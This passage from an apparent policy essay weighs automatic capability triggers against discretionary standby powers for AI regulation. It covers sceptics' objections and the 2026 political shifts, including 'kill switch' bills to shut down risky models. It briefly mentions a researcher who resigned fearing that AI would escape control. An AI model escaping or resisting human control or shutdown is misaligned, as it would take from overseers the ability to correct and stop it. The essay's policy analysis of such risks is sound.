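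Disclosure would at least give these legislators the same facts to argue over. Standby powers would not settle the argument, because an official would have to side with one of them every year, possibly just before an election. A milder response would help somewhat. If the trigger required only outside testing, and both legislators thought that worthwhile at 10 percent, the second would agree after four years instead of seven.

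### Sceptics

Clark wrote in *Import AI 405* (March 2025) that everything he had advocated was useful on both short and long timelines: outside testing of AI, economic monitoring, investment in chips and electricity, and better security at AI companies. He thought these measures would "almost certainly not" be enough if powerful AI came in late 2026 or 2027. He then listed measures that people might regret if it did not come that soon, including extreme security, compulsory testing before release, and dramatic public warnings that could lead people to ignore later ones. Clark did not endorse these measures, though he thought people with short timelines might want them.

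Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* makes the same point more forcefully. Amodei had argued that governments should start with transparency and use the evidence to design stronger rules, while estimating that powerful AI was one or two years away. The article argues that his approach "looks dangerously naive" on that estimate. The first thought experiment supports this criticism of relying on disclosure alone, and Amodei has largely accepted it. In the June 2026 essay that accompanied Anthropic's legislative proposal, he wrote that transparency measures were not enough but had "felt like all that was possible". He now wants compulsory testing, one of the measures Clark had worried about regretting.

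Other sceptics think conditions are pointless because no signal short of a catastrophe would persuade governments. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat and former technology executive, told reporters that Congress never does anything until it has "a holy heck moment" (Associated Press' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026)). Dean Ball's support for SB 53 is a small counterexample, since it came after OpenAI's o1 met a condition he had set in advance. But he only had to persuade himself, and the law was light-touch. A legislature would have to persuade people who had never agreed to the condition.

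An automatic trigger partly answers these sceptics, because nobody has to be persuaded to act once the condition is met. Legislators would still have to pass the law beforehand, and a later majority could repeal it. The sceptics are therefore probably right about powers that an official must choose to use, but less clearly right about modest duties that take effect automatically.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, who expect human and organizational change to set the pace of AI's effects, object for a different reason. They think many AI executives and some of the industry's strongest critics make the same mistake of focusing almost entirely on capabilities. The three expect highly capable models to remain widely available, and want governments to do far more to build resilience, society's ability to withstand misuse and accidents. Halting one company's model would not fix a hospital's vulnerable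 software, which attackers could exploit using another model.

This seriously challenges capability thresholds because it suggests legislators may be measuring the wrong thing. But resilience is also hard to build quickly. If institutions change as slowly as the three authors believe, most hospitals would still be vulnerable when the danger arrived on Kokotajlo's forecast. Officials could combine the approaches by using a capability finding both to restrict a model and to release money for defenses, which would shift the argument to how to divide the budget.

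### What 2026 suggests

The summer of 2026 was a partial test, because people with different forecasts saw the same alarming events. But no American law contained a trigger that the attacks could meet, so that summer cannot show how people would have behaved under a condition they had accepted beforehand.

Several politicians and AI developers shifted their positions. Newsom, who had vetoed a shutdown requirement in 2024, asked his agencies how to create one. On 23 July members of the House unveiled a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). In September Republican Senator John Kennedy said he would propose requiring developers to be able to switch off their systems, and Senate majority leader John Thune spoke of finding a "path forward" on legislation with Klobuchar. Amodei called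 for a slowdown, and OpenAI endorsed bills it had not supported before.

A trigger that settled every question about timelines would not have made President Trump and Amodei agree on regulation. Trump's forecast is at least as dramatic as Amodei's, but he concludes that the United States must beat China and that regulation would get in the way. He did not change his position, writing on 21 September that he would not stifle something that would be "bigger than the Industrial Revolution", and that the Justice Department could "rein things in" if necessary. House Speaker Mike Johnson largely deferred to him. Investors and founders at San Francisco's Tech Week in October were also enthusiastic about the hands-off approach, and some expected it to increase profits at companies building AI for defense.

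Narayanan and Kapoor have changed their position only a little, if at all. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argued that keeping AI under control did not require "drastic policy interventions". In November 2026 they and Bommasani wrote that adapting to advanced AI would require "dramatic institutional change". The two statements are compatible, because reforming courts and hospitals differs from restricting AI developers. Erdil still thinks it is too early to pause.

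The people who changed their positions also had reasons besides the evidence. ABC News reports that critics suspected Amodei and Altman of trying to please investors before their companies' stock market listings and the midterm elections. Sources quoted by LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, said that the negotiations among Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune were largely a response to the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who feared that AI would escape control. A resignation is not a measured capability, and no one drafting a trigger would have listed it as a condition.
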